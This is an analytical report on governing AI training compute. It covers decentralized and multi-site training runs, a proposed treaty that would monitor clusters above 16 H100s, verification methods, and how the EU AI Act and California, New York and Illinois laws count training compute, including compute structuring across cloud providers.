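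These figures are inconsistent. At 110 megabits per second, the upload would take 143 seconds, and downloading 19 other updates at 500 megabits per second would take another ten minutes, so the chips would compute only about 62% of the time. If the speeds were in megabytes per second, the upload would take 18 seconds and the downloads 75, which is much closer to the reported time. The real links therefore probably ran at about 0.9 gigabits per second for uploads and 4 for downloads, still far below either network speed in the US texts.

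This way of exchanging updates also makes it hard to add contributors, because every contributor downloads every accepted update. With 200 contributors instead of 20, the downloads would take about 13 minutes per round even at 4 gigabits per second. In a ring, by contrast, the traffic on each link hardly depends on the number of sites.

#### Checking strangers' work

An open run needs protection against people who want the reward without doing the work. In Covenant AI's system, a program called a validator applies a contributor's update to the model and measures whether the loss falls on a small sample of text. Each contributor is assigned different data. If an update lowers the loss more on other text than on the assigned data, the contributor gets a negative score, because the contributor may have copied someone else's update. The system also scales every update to a typical size so that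 no contributor can dominate the average.

On average, 24.4 contributors submitted updates in each round, and about three in ten submissions went unused. If the rejected contributors did as much computing as the others, the run used about 6.9 × 10^23 FLOP in total. A law based on training compute would need to specify whether rejected work counts.

#### Quality

Lidin and colleagues compared the model with two of similar size from conventional data centers:

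| | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 4.8 × 10^23 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 8.4 × 10^23 |
| MMLU | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% |
| HellaSwag | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 75.9% | 76.4% | 80.4% |

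This is a good result for the amount of computing, though the comparison models were old by 2026. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and public training data has improved since, so the lead on MMLU may owe more to data than to the training method. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), which introduced SparseLoCo, gives the 72-billion-parameter model a score of 61.1% after about a trillion tokens, below both comparison models. Covenant AI finished the run with a short phase on higher-quality text, including instructions and mathematics, which probably explains much of the later gain.

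### Core Automation's two clusters

In November 2026, Core Automation trained a mixture-of-experts model with about 32 billion parameters on two different clusters connected at 25 gigabits per second. Jerry Tworek, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the company to build "the most automated AI lab in the world". According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*, it is developing new learning algorithms and alternatives to the transformer, the standard design for language models.

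Light in fiber takes at least 0.07 seconds to travel 9,000 miles (about 14,500 kilometers). Sending 32 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes about 20 seconds at 25 gigabits per second, so bandwidth matters far more than distance. If a training step took 5 seconds and the clusters synchronized after every step, the chips would be idle 80% of the time. Synchronizing every 100 steps would reduce the idle time to 4%, even without compression.

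A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so multiplying six by all 32 billion parameters and the number of tokens would overstate this run's training compute.

Core Automation reported about 1% lower bits per byte than standard training achieved with the same compute. Bits per byte measures how well a model predicts text. A model that assigns high probabilities to the words that actually come next can serve as a good text compressor, and the measure is the average number of bits it would need to store one byte of unseen text. Lower is better. It follows from the loss:

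bits per byte = loss per token / (0.693 × bytes per token)

A model with a loss of 2.00 and an average of 4.5 bytes per token scores 0.641 bits per byte, and a 1% improvement lowers that to 0.635. Unlike loss and perplexity, bits per byte can be compared between models that split text into tokens differently, because it is divided by the length of the text in bytes.

The gain is small but useful. Standard training would need a little over 20% more compute to improve by 1%, according to the scaling formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to Google's experiments. Their 10-billion-parameter model gained only 0.2% from DiLoCo with two replicas. Core Automation's larger gain could come from a better method or from a less carefully tuned standard run. Its run also used only two clusters, which is the easiest case. The result is stronger evidence that the 9,000-mile distance did no harm than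 that splitting a run improves the model.

### How far internet training trails the frontier

Epoch AI surveyed more than 100 papers on decentralized training at the end of 2025. It found that the compute of the largest runs over the internet had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier training compute grew about fivefold a year. Epoch AI calculated that if both trends continued, internet runs would take five and a half years to close the thousandfold gap to frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4.

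Lidin and colleagues call Covenant-72B, which came after the survey, the largest run of its kind by both compute and model size. Epoch AI's range for earlier runs extends to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than Covenant-72B used. But the largest earlier model it names, Consilience from the startup Nous Research, would have taken about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP, based on its 40 billion parameters and 1.2 trillion tokens. From INTELLECT-1 to the Covenant-72B report, compute grew eightfold in 16 months, or about fivefold a year. At that rate the gap to the frontier would not close, though two runs can't establish a trend.

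Epoch AI does not expect bandwidth to be the main limit. INTELLECT-1 used only two basic techniques. Epoch AI estimated that stronger compression would allow a model eight times as large, which would normally take about 64 times the training compute. Letting replicas train during the exchange could allow another fourfold increase. However, the quality penalty would be larger. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that a run on 10,000 nodes would need six times the compute of a centralized run.

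It considers getting enough computers the harder problem. It put the throughput of Covenant AI's network at 9 × 10^17 useful operations per second, about 1/300 of a frontier data center. That seems ten times too high, because the batch size and round length in the Covenant-72B report imply about 8.5 × 10^16 with 20 contributors, or roughly 1/3,500 of a frontier data center. Epoch AI's estimate that networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000 also fits the lower figure.

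The bottom of that range comes from Folding@home, a project in which volunteers' computers simulated proteins. At its peak it performed 2.4 × 10^18 operations per second, enough for about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Kryś and colleagues caution that this speed does not carry over directly to AI training, which is a very different kind of work. The top of the range comes from Bitcoin, whose miners have about $30 billion of equipment. The same money spent on AI chips would pay for a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

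Folding@home's total is a fifth of the 2023 order's run threshold, while Bitcoin's is 30 times that threshold. The potential scale of decentralized training therefore depends largely on whether projects can pay contributors as well as Bitcoin does. Covenant AI has taken a step toward this with its blockchain rewards, but a company with billions of dollars would get more from its own data center. Prime Intellect trained its later and larger model, INTELLECT-3, in one place. Epoch AI concluded that decentralized runs were unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

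Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out than the pre-training in these runs. For *INTELLECT-2* (2025), Prime Intellect used an open network of contributors to further train an existing 32-billion-parameter model. More than 800 nodes used copies of the model to write attempted solutions, and a separate group of machines updated the parameters. The contributors could work with a slightly outdated copy, so they didn't have to wait for each update. They did about four times as much computing as the machines that updated the model. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which the trained model did worse than the original, although they are unsure whether decentralization was the cause.

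### Who controls the computers

Neither internet run came close to the old US site threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s, even with all its machines combined. At 8-bit precision, INTELLECT-1's 112 H100s had about 0.2% of that capacity, and 20 Covenant-72B contributors with eight B200s each had about 0.7%. Reaching the threshold would take about 2,800 such contributors. At Covenant-72B's efficiency, they could complete 10^26 FLOP in about 100 days, but they would need a different way of exchanging updates. Otherwise, each contributor would have to download more than 5 terabytes per round.

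Questioning a single contributor would tell a regulator little about such a run. The contributor owns one server and did not choose the training data or the size of the model. Working alone, it would have needed about three and a half years to train Covenant-72B. Yet it holds a complete copy of the current model after every round, just as every other contributor does. Someone who supplied a twentieth of the computing could keep the whole result. (This mattered little here, because both companies published their models for anyone to download.)

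The organizers know much more. In Prime Intellect's software, each node was supposed to send a signal every two seconds, and the software removed any node that sent none for six seconds, so the company had an up-to-date count of the machines. It could have reported that count, though perhaps not the legal names of all the participants who used online handles.

Covenant AI had less control over who joined, but it still ran the training. It extended the training schedule when fewer people took part than planned, reduced the size of the outer updates when progress stalled, and limited each round to 20 contributors. A regulator could therefore have found people able to answer questions about the run and change its course. It could also have looked at the validator and the Cloudflare storage. Kryś and colleagues worry about a future network in which the participants' machines take over all these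 functions, leaving nobody who could shut it down. Closing individual sites might then achieve little, since such a network could replace the lost machines and continue.

Core Automation's run is simpler in this respect, because one company knew about both clusters and decided what they would train. But the clusters are 9,000 miles apart and almost certainly in different countries, so a national register of sites would probably list at most one of them. The entry would show an outside link of 25 gigabits per second, a quarter of the network speed in the 2023 order.

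An official could try to detect the connection from the traffic between the clusters. Kryś and colleagues suggest looking at how much data a group of computers exchanges and with which addresses, but they point out that INTELLECT-1 communicated only once every 38 minutes and that a developer could vary the interval to hide the pattern. For a run like Core Automation's, asking the company which sites it used would be much easier than identifying them from network traffic.

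## A proposed treaty that registers clusters above 16 H100s

Governments that want to catch runs like INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B could lower the site threshold until any site below it has too little computing power to matter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach nearly to its limit, with a draft treaty that would put every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents under international monitoring. At 16-bit precision, that threshold is about 1/6,300 of the old US threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s.

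Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, published the draft treaty in November 2025 and later revised it. It is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to do so safely. They fear that superintelligence could otherwise cause human extinction, and they expect that the halt might have to last for decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement and try to bring in nearly all other countries.

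Unlike the US order, which used its site threshold to gather information, the treaty would use one to enforce a ban. Large training runs need many chips, so a developer should not be able to complete a prohibited run unnoticed if inspectors monitor every sizable group of chips.

### Limits on training

The agreement would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the level at which the US order required a report. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers could use only techniques on an approved list. Their government would have to report each run in advance, along with its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the facility would have to approve it in writing. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need neither a report nor approval. The paper's commentary describes the middle band as requiring reports but not approval, which contradicts the treaty article.

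A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of existing models. By the paper's count, 50 to 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download some of them, so a treaty could no longer keep people from using those, but it could still prevent large modifications.

These limits are low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3 used about three times the prohibited amount, and both INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B would have needed approval. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they limit compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They chose a conservative figure partly because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability, by about a factor of three each year.

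### How long 16 H100s would take

At 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s would reach the prohibited level after:

10^24 FLOP / (16 × 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 5 years

The authors' own calculation assumes 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization, which they call realistic but optimistic:

| Assumptions | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 40% utilization | 18 days | 5 years |
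| 8-bit, 50% utilization | 7.3 days | 2 years |

The treaty's threshold does constrain a training run at a single site. A developer who stayed just below it would need years to finish the run, while frontier training runs usually take months. Staying just below the US threshold, by contrast, would have added little time.

The site threshold does less to enforce the lower training limit of 10^22 FLOP. A developer with 16 H100s could pass that limit in less than three weeks without any inspector present. The proposal allows this on the grounds that models trained at that scale have so far appeared harmless.

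The definitions also close a gap in the US texts, which didn't specify a number format. The draft rates chips by multiplying their speed by the number of bits in each input, so an H100 has the same rating at 8 bits as at 16. The rating excludes sparsity. The training limits, however, count 8-bit operations in full, so the two-year figure is the relevant one for a developer who can train well in that format.

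Both figures would become less reassuring if algorithms kept improving. After two more years at the same rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10^23, which 16 H100s could deliver in under seven months even on the slower assumptions. This is why the agreement would also restrict research into more efficient training. Its technical body could also lower the training limits and the cluster threshold, and the proposal mentions 8 H100-equivalents as a possible next step.

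### Which chips count together

Because small sites can train together, the treaty has to specify when to add them up. The original draft defines a covered chip cluster as "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" above 16 H100-equivalents. Chips form a networked cluster if they meet any one of these conditions:

- They are in the same place.
- The links between the machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total.
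- They work together over a network.

The US order required a cluster to be in a single data center and to have a fast network. The draft treaty would require only one of these, so a storeroom full of unconnected chips would count. The draft also measures bandwidth as the total across all links, whereas the Commerce Department's proposal left open whether to add them up.

The phrase "any set of AI chips" has no such conditions. Read literally, it covers any 17 H100s in the world, even if the chips belong to different owners in different countries and have never exchanged data. Every H100 would then be part of a covered cluster, because there are always 16 others to group it with.

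This was almost certainly unintended. Another article allows chips outside covered clusters to remain unmonitored, which would make no sense if every chip were in one. One example given of a covered cluster is three servers with eight H100s each in the same building, and the building would be irrelevant if location did not matter. The commentary also discusses training across several sets of chips that are each below the threshold. The best reading is that unconnected sites count separately. The wording still needs fixing, because the draft would let countries use sabotage or even military force against violators as a last resort.

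The most important condition for low-communication training is that chips work together over a network, because this condition sets no minimum network speed. Each INTELLECT-1 server had eight H100s, half the treaty's limit, and its links ran at 4 gigabits per second or less. Since the servers were training one model, they would count as one cluster of up to 112 H100s under the treaty, while neither of the US texts would have combined them.

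But this condition depends on what the chips are doing. Before the run began, the same servers could have been separate small sets that nobody had to register. An inspector who found one set would see eight chips and an internet connection, which many ordinary users also have. The rule would count the right machines together once officials knew about the run, but it would not help them discover it.

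The draft also does not require a cluster's chips to be under common control. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition that does, counting chips in many locations as one cluster if a single entity controls them. That definition suits a company with several campuses, regardless of the speed of the links between them, but it fits less well when 30 different companies and individuals supply the servers, as they did for INTELLECT-1.

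Scher and colleagues add several rules aimed at small clusters. Countries could not split up a covered cluster to escape the threshold, rotate chips among sites to defeat monitoring, or link small sets of chips into an unmonitored cluster. These rules would prohibit compute structuring with a country's own hardware. The agreement would also restrict research on distributed training that could let developers build superintelligence outside monitored facilities. This restriction would probably affect further work on DiLoCo. It could slow improvements but not remove what developers already know, because Google, Prime Intellect and Covenant AI have already published their methods.

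### Why the revised draft also limits memory

The original draft measured clusters only by computing capacity. According to its commentary, memory matters for training but is less important than speed. The revised draft covers any cluster that exceeds a limit on either computing capacity or memory. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a 2026 study from the same institute, found that a limit on computing capacity alone is not enough against distributed training.

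Memory matters because DiLoCo and similar methods need a full replica of the model at every site. Sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, that is enough for a model of about 80 billion parameters, not counting working data. Chips differ in how much memory they have relative to their speed, so a memory limit restricts the size of the model a site can hold more directly than a limit on speed does. It also works when a developer adds sites, because extra replicas add computing power but do not make room for a larger model.

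The memory limit would restrict which models a group of small sites could train, but a large enough group could still carry out the prohibited amount of training. By the usual approximation, training a model with 80 billion parameters on about 2.1 trillion tokens takes 10^24 FLOP. Meta used roughly as much text for LLaMA-2-70B. The limit would also restrict developers less if they learned to split a replica between sites, as Pluralis Research has done with a much smaller model.

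### How governments would track the chips

Within 120 days, each country would have to move its covered clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of them. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers, and the links between them. Countries would have to update it every 90 days. They would also have to give two weeks' notice and get approval before moving any AI chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had certified their destruction.

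This system tracks individual chips because buildings are a less reliable guide. Scher and Thiergart (2024) made this argument a year earlier in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. A government can probably find 100,000 H100s in one place. But if a developer spreads them over 20 sites, each site needs only about 6 megawatts, and hundreds of ordinary data centers use more than that. Most data centers held no AI chips in 2024, so a search for buildings would involve many irrelevant inspections, whereas the chips come from fewer than 20 factories. A chip inventory also makes it possible to total an owner's chips across sites.

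New chips are easier to track because inspectors could follow them from the factory. For chips already in use, Scher and colleagues would have officials collect sales records from manufacturers and distributors and interview people who build and maintain data centers. They consider clusters of 100,000 chips easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and think those below 100 may be quite difficult to find.

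Under the proposed timetable, authorities would register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100. Registering the smallest covered clusters would take two years. That is more realistic than the treaty article's 120-day deadline, but a country that followed the timetable would violate the article.

#### Six ways to verify compliance

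A register is only as good as the checks behind it. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. Verifiers must confirm that declared work really took place as described, that it followed the rules, that declared clusters did no other large-scale work, and that there are no undeclared clusters. A violator would choose whichever task the verifiers perform worst, so strong checks on declared facilities are of little use if a country can easily keep others secret. The researchers identify six largely independent layers of verification:

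| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep signed records of their work | Current features are probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | Devices record samples of the data sent between chips | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Verifiers compare measurements such as power use with the declared work | Measurements are imprecise |
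| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Verifiers question employees | Employees may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Governments spy on each other | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence could begin soon, because they need no new technology. The other three layers need years of development. Security features built into chips would reveal the most about what the chips are doing, but governments might have to replace millions of chips before they could trust the features.

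Baker and colleagues treat inspections for undeclared clusters only as a supplement, partly because developers can increasingly train on many smaller clusters. They have more confidence in whistleblowers and in chain-of-custody checks, in which verifiers choose chips at random and confirm their location and owner, from manufacture to destruction. If 1% of the chips on a register were missing, a random check of 300 would find at least one missing chip about 95% of the time, whether the missing chips were all in one building or scattered over a hundred. But this method cannot find chips that never entered the records.

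Whistleblowing also works better against a large project than a small one. The technical paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft's staff, and many people could report a secret project of that size. A cluster just above the treaty's limit could belong to a small team. Baker and colleagues designed their layers for activities that use thousands of chips over several months, and they suggest that users of small quantities might be exempt from chain-of-custody checks. Their analysis is therefore better evidence that the treaty could detect a large run spread across small sites than that it could find every cluster of 17 H100s.

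The draft treaty would protect whistleblowers with anonymous reporting channels and offers of asylum, and it would void any contract that forbids them to speak. Countries could request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site. The host would have to allow access within 24 hours, but no country would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year. Every member of the treaty's Executive Council would also have to approve each inspection, and the council would initially consist of the United States and China. The draft does not stop either country from blocking an inspection on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence services, whistleblowers and the inspectors already stationed at declared facilities.

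### Burden and privacy

The Commerce Department expected its reporting rule to affect no more than 15 companies. A threshold of 16 H100s would also cover universities, startups and many ordinary businesses. Many of them would have to move their chips, because Scher and colleagues want to consolidate clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents into a manageable number of facilities. The owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely for permitted work. Scher and colleagues do not consider this too onerous, since cloud customers already work that way, and they suggest offering compensation or subsidized electricity. Their argument is reasonable for a business that runs finished models, but weaker for a laboratory whose research the treaty would restrict.

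The 16-H100 threshold is partly meant to spare individuals, since that many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Falling prices would gradually weaken this protection. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.3-fold each year. At that rate, the same capacity would cost about $135,000 after five years. The treaty would slow this trend by restricting the design of better AI chips, but that would also hurt everyone who uses them.

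Scher and Thiergart also warn that monitoring could invade people's privacy if it extended to consumer hardware, and endanger security if it extended to military data centers. To address this, the draft treaty leaves small sets of chips alone and uses less intrusive methods at sensitive sites. Inspectors could see training data under supervision but not remove it. Baker and colleagues would protect privacy partly by limiting verification to thousands of chips. The draft treaty, with its threshold of 16 H100s, lacks that safeguard.

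Scher and colleagues also respond to the broader objection that such a system could help authoritarian governments. They argue that an unregulated race carries a greater risk, because superintelligence could give whoever controls it unrivaled power. This reply depends on their view that superintelligence may come soon. A reader who doubts that would see much less justification for a large new surveillance system.

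### Existing chips and political will

Scher and colleagues argue that old chips are worth finding even though new ones will soon provide most of the world's computing power, because the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, not on their share of the total. That is right for a fixed training limit, since a given number of hidden chips can perform the same run however many others exist. They estimate that smugglers had already brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China. Even the low end of that range is about the capacity that the US order treated as reportable at a single site. Asking owners to report their chips voluntarily would not be enough, because the United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding some.

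The technology for remote monitoring is not ready either. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most needed to verify a treaty were also the least mature. Meters built into chips, for example, could take up to four years to develop and another four to become widespread. Scher and colleagues would start by giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips and switching off any chips whose use the inspectors cannot verify. This would avoid waiting for new hardware but require each country to admit foreign inspectors to some of its most valuable facilities.

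The authors acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable in any other field, and expect governments to act once they understand the danger. For the meantime, they outline a gradual path. The United States and China would first improve communication and share information. Later, they would exchange the locations and capacities of data centers used for high-consequence AI systems and notify each other before major training runs. The two governments could take these steps without agreeing to a ban or searching for every cluster above 16 H100s.

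## Laws that count the training run or the developer

The EU AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 attach duties to a model and its developer. All four use a run threshold, so the developer adds up the operations that went into the model, wherever the chips were. The draft treaty instead attaches duties to hardware, so it has to define which chips belong together.

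The hypothetical company with three data centers of 40,000 H100s each had no reportable site under the 2023 order. A training run across all three at 40% utilization would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about two and a half days and the three states' threshold of 10^26 in about 24 days. The speed of the links between the sites would not affect whether the run counted under these laws.

### Who reports, and when

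Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its provider, usually the developer, must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission expects providers to estimate the total compute before the main training run starts, since they have to reserve the chips in advance. The Commission can therefore learn of a large run before it begins. The notice must give the estimated FLOP to two significant figures and explain the method.

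These duties have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to any "frontier developer" that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The developer must publish a short report when it releases the model. It must tell the state about critical safety incidents, such as a death caused by loss of control over a model, within 15 days of discovering them. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic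 risk from using their models internally.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary. The amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, from the New York State Senate, has the same thresholds for operations and revenue as California's law. When it takes effect on January 1, 2027, large developers will need a current disclosure statement on file before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state.

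According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the first version of the act defined a large developer as one with more than $100 million in total computing costs for training frontier models. That test would have covered a company's spending across sites and training runs. Under the revenue test, a startup that has raised billions of dollars but has few customers can train a frontier model without taking on the heavier duties.

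Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that closely tracks California's and New York's definitions and thresholds (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). It is the first state law to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

| Law | Run threshold | What the developer sends the government | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
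| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notice of the model, with its estimated training compute | In force since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Incident reports within 15 days; risk summaries from large developers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Incident reports within 72 hours; risk summaries and disclosure statements from large developers | From January 2027 |
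| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP | Incident reports within 72 hours; disclosure statements and, later, audit reports from large developers | From January 2027; audits from 2028 |

Only the EU law requires the developer to report how much computing it used. California requires a report when the model is released, after training has finished. That report lists items such as the model's languages, intended uses and release date, but not its training compute. A developer that keeps a model for its own use doesn't have to publish the report, although a large developer must still send the summaries about internal use.

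The EU law covers only models that a provider places on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. The Commission counts some internal uses as placing a model on the market, such as those essential to a service for others. A company that trains a model abroad and never uses or offers it in the EU does not have to notify the Commission.

### What the Commission adds together

The guidelines offer two ways to estimate training compute. One is the usual approximation of six times the parameters times the tokens. The other starts from the hardware:

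training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilization

The formula does not include location. If the number of chips changes during the run, the provider calculates each period separately and adds the results. This works for methods like Decoupled DiLoCo, which lets sites join and leave. A provider that uses several kinds of chips takes a weighted average of their speeds.

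The formula also avoids the dispute over number formats that complicated the US site threshold. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. Rating an H100 at 8 bits instead of 16 doubles its peak speed but halves its utilization for the same work, so the total doesn't change.

As a general rule, providers must count all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines give examples on both sides:

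| Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that updates the parameters | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly available |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one or starts from | Training a "parent" model whose outputs teach this one (distillation) |
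| | Failed experiments, and auxiliary models such as those that score answers |

The total therefore includes the local steps of every DiLoCo replica, because they all contribute to the shared parameters. It also includes the compute used at a site that never updates the model. For example, Microsoft's network would allow one data center to generate training data while another trains on it. If the first used 4 × 10^25 FLOP and the second 8 × 10^25, the EU total would be 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, as long as the data stayed private.

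It is less clear whether that model would pass the states' threshold of 10^26. Their laws count the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", but do not mention synthetic data. If a court decided that generating the data was not part of the training run, the model would fall 20% short of the threshold.

In 2024, Harned anticipated a gap in how the AI Act treats distillation. A company could train a large model that it never offers in the EU, then use it to teach a smaller one for the EU market. The guidelines count the compute used to produce the teacher's private training data, but not the compute used to train the teacher. However, the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact, even if its training compute is below the threshold.

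#### Work by several parties

When a group of organizations develops a model together, the European Commission usually treats the group's coordinator as the provider, though it may choose the group itself. For Covenant-72B, the coordinator would probably be Covenant AI. The model's compute total would include the accepted contributors' work even though other people owned the machines.

The guidelines don't specifically address Covenant AI's rejected updates. They do require a developer that generates 100 samples of data and keeps the best ten to count the compute used for all 100, because it needed them all to make the selection. The rejected updates probably don't count, though, because they neither changed the model nor helped to produce the accepted ones. Counting them would make no practical difference, because either way the run used more than 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the Commission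 generally considers a text model to be general-purpose, and less than a tenth of the threshold for systemic risk.

New York defines a "person" to include joint ventures and any "group of persons acting in concert". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* had the same definition when the bill first passed the state senate. Under this wording, thirty companies and individuals who pooled their servers, as in INTELLECT-1, could be a single frontier developer if they trained a large enough model. California's act has no such definition. It counts the computing power "the person has used", which plausibly includes machines that a startup directs but does not own. Its rule on affiliates counts their revenue but does not mention their computing power.

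Training compute is harder to add up when independent companies train a model in sequence. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and another downloads it and trains it further with 2.5 × 10^24. Training the finished model took 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP in total, just over the EU threshold. But the Commission generally treats the second company as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Here it used 31%, so neither company would normally have to notify the Commission. If the second company worked on behalf of the first, its compute would count toward the first company's total.

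### No independent record of the hardware

All four laws rely on the developer to count its own operations. In the EU, the provider can choose any method as long as it believes the result is accurate to within 30%. A provider could therefore honestly estimate 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that used 1.04 × 10^25. This margin of error matters little for frontier models, which are far above the threshold.

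A larger problem is that a regulator has nothing to compare the estimate with. None of the four laws replaces the 2023 order's duty on cluster owners or creates a chip registry like the one in the draft treaty. The Commission can demand information from a provider, presumably including a list of the data centers it used, but it first has to know which provider to ask.

New York's disclosure statement lists a large developer's owners, its offices in the state and three people to contact, but it does not have to mention chips or data centers. The office that administers the act may consider additional reporting requirements, so it might be able to ask large developers which sites they used for each frontier model without a new law.

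An Illinois auditor will be able to see more. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that a developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. But the auditor checks whether the developer complied with the framework requirements, and only large frontier developers need an auditor. A company that undercounts its computing operations, and so doesn't classify itself as a frontier developer, will not hire one.

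Employees could reveal an undercount. California specifically protects employees who report a violation of SB 53 if they are responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineers who schedule the chips are more likely to know the true total. Many of them will not have that responsibility, but the state's general whistleblower law still protects them.

Enforcement is also weakest for small developers, the companies a government is likely to know least about. In both California and New York, the fines for missing or false reports apply only to large frontier developers. A company with little revenue that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must still publish a report and disclose incidents, but the acts set no fine if it doesn't.

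California may address the lack of outside evidence. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the act's definitions. It must consider whether people outside the company can verify that a developer or model is covered. A definition based partly on hardware would be easier to check, but the state would have to decide which sites' hardware to count together.

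### Compute structuring and cloud customers

Developers that rent chips leave records with cloud companies, but each company may see only its own share of a run. Suppose the three data centers in the example each belong to a different cloud company, and one developer rents them all for 50 days. The run totals about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, twice the states' threshold, but each company supplies and sees only about 6.8 × 10^25, which is below the threshold.

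A developer might split a training run across providers for an ordinary reason, such as a shortage of chips at any one of them. Splitting it to avoid regulation is called compute structuring. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) compares this to splitting a large bank transaction into smaller ones. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so someone who wants to avoid a report might deposit $9,000 twice.

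Run thresholds are more robust than site thresholds because a developer must still report on the whole model, however it divides the work. Splitting the run only makes a missing report harder for others to notice.

Banks deal with structuring by identifying their customers and looking at transactions together. Seferis and Fist propose something similar for cloud computing. Providers would verify who rents their chips and share information about large jobs with each other or with a central regulator, possibly using customer identifiers instead of legal names to protect privacy. The regulator could add up each customer's computing across all the providers.

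Heim and Pilz made a similar proposal to Transformer. They argued that cloud companies already know who rents large amounts of computing from them, so a government program for sharing that information could reveal a training run split among several companies.

The effect of a reporting rule depends heavily on its threshold. If providers reported only customers who used 10^26 operations, they would miss all three parts of the 50-day run. If they reported every customer who used more than 10^24, a developer would have to split a 10^26 run across at least 100 providers to avoid being reported. But about 290 H100s can perform 10^24 operations in 100 days, so the lower threshold would also cover many customers with no plans to train a frontier model.

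Such a system would need many participants as well. Fewer than ten cloud companies may be able to support a whole frontier training run, as Seferis and Fist assume, but much smaller companies can supply part of one. A tenth of a 10^26 run takes only about 2,900 H100s for 100 days. The system would also have to work across borders, and Seferis and Fist consider cooperation among the United States, the EU and China the main obstacle. They suggest that providers could begin voluntarily.

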